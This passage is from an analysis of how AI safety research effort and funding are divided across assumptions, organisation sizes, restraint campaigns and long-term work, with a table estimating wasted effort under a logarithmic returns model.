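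The counts disagree about how small the alternative is. Theory and new designs produce 10 percent of the outputs but employ only about 2 percent of the workers. If returns are logarithmic, so that each assumption's ideal share is its probability of being right, the two divisions would in effect waste this much of the field's effort:

| Chance that future AI will resemble present systems | Waste if 10% of effort covers the alternative | Waste if 2% does |
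|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 80% | 4% | 26% |
| 60% | 27% | 60% |

Someone who thinks resemblance is 90 percent likely and trusts the output figures has no reason to object to the current division, while someone who puts the likelihood at 60 percent should be alarmed by either figure. Returns may also differ between the two kinds of work. Coefficient Giving says it expanded its technical grants because more capable models had made safety experiments more tractable, which is a good reason for the field to favor that work. The field's earlier emphasis on reinforcement learning shows that such judgments can be wrong.

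Counting agendas by subject can also miss how similarly researchers think. Campos and Schiff partly attribute the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" to the influence of one intellectual community, which grew up around MIRI and a shared blog. Two researchers from that community might work on different agendas but have the same blind spots.

### Too thin a spread?

Safety effort can rest on a narrow set of assumptions and still be scattered across many small organisations. Of the 66 active technical organisations in the headcount's table, 38 have five or fewer full-time workers, and those 38 together employ about a fifth of the total. If many agendas need a larger team to achieve anything, much of this effort may be spread too thinly.

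A small group can still be effective, since a theorist can do useful work alone and several small groups may collaborate on one problem. Funders can also help promising groups grow. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had about ten technical workers in the 2025 count. If small groups with similar assumptions are the problem, merging some of them would reduce diversity only a little, while closing the few small groups with unusual assumptions would reduce it much more.

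### Too little on slowing AI?

The headcount includes 35 full-time workers at PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, which campaign to halt or restrict advanced AI development. They make up about 3 percent of the field. Under the same logarithmic rule, that share is right only for someone who gives slowing AI a weight of about 3 percent. Someone who gives it 20 percent would want about 220 workers on it.

This suggests that restraint gets a small share of effort, which is not necessarily a mistake. Other advocates and policy researchers also work on restraint, as do diplomats outside the field. Campaigns can interfere with one another, and success may depend more on political events than on staff. Funding for restraint also seems small, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's backer lists speed limits and off-switches among his priorities, and the fund's share of the money in the table is set to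 fall from about 6 percent to less than 2.

### Too little long-term work?

The figures don't show whether Ord is right that people neglect work needing five years or more, because nobody records when projects are expected to produce results. The small share for theory seems to support him, but training programmes also take years to produce results, and several of them are counted under miscellaneous research in the headcount.

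Coefficient Giving's history shows why long-term grants matter. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, whose first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with about 100 fellows. This is one success chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show what the average long-term grant achieves.

The direction of new spending is also unclear. Coefficient Giving has created a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines, but it hasn't published how much money each approach receives. Funders could supply this evidence by recording the year they expect each grant's work to start making a difference.
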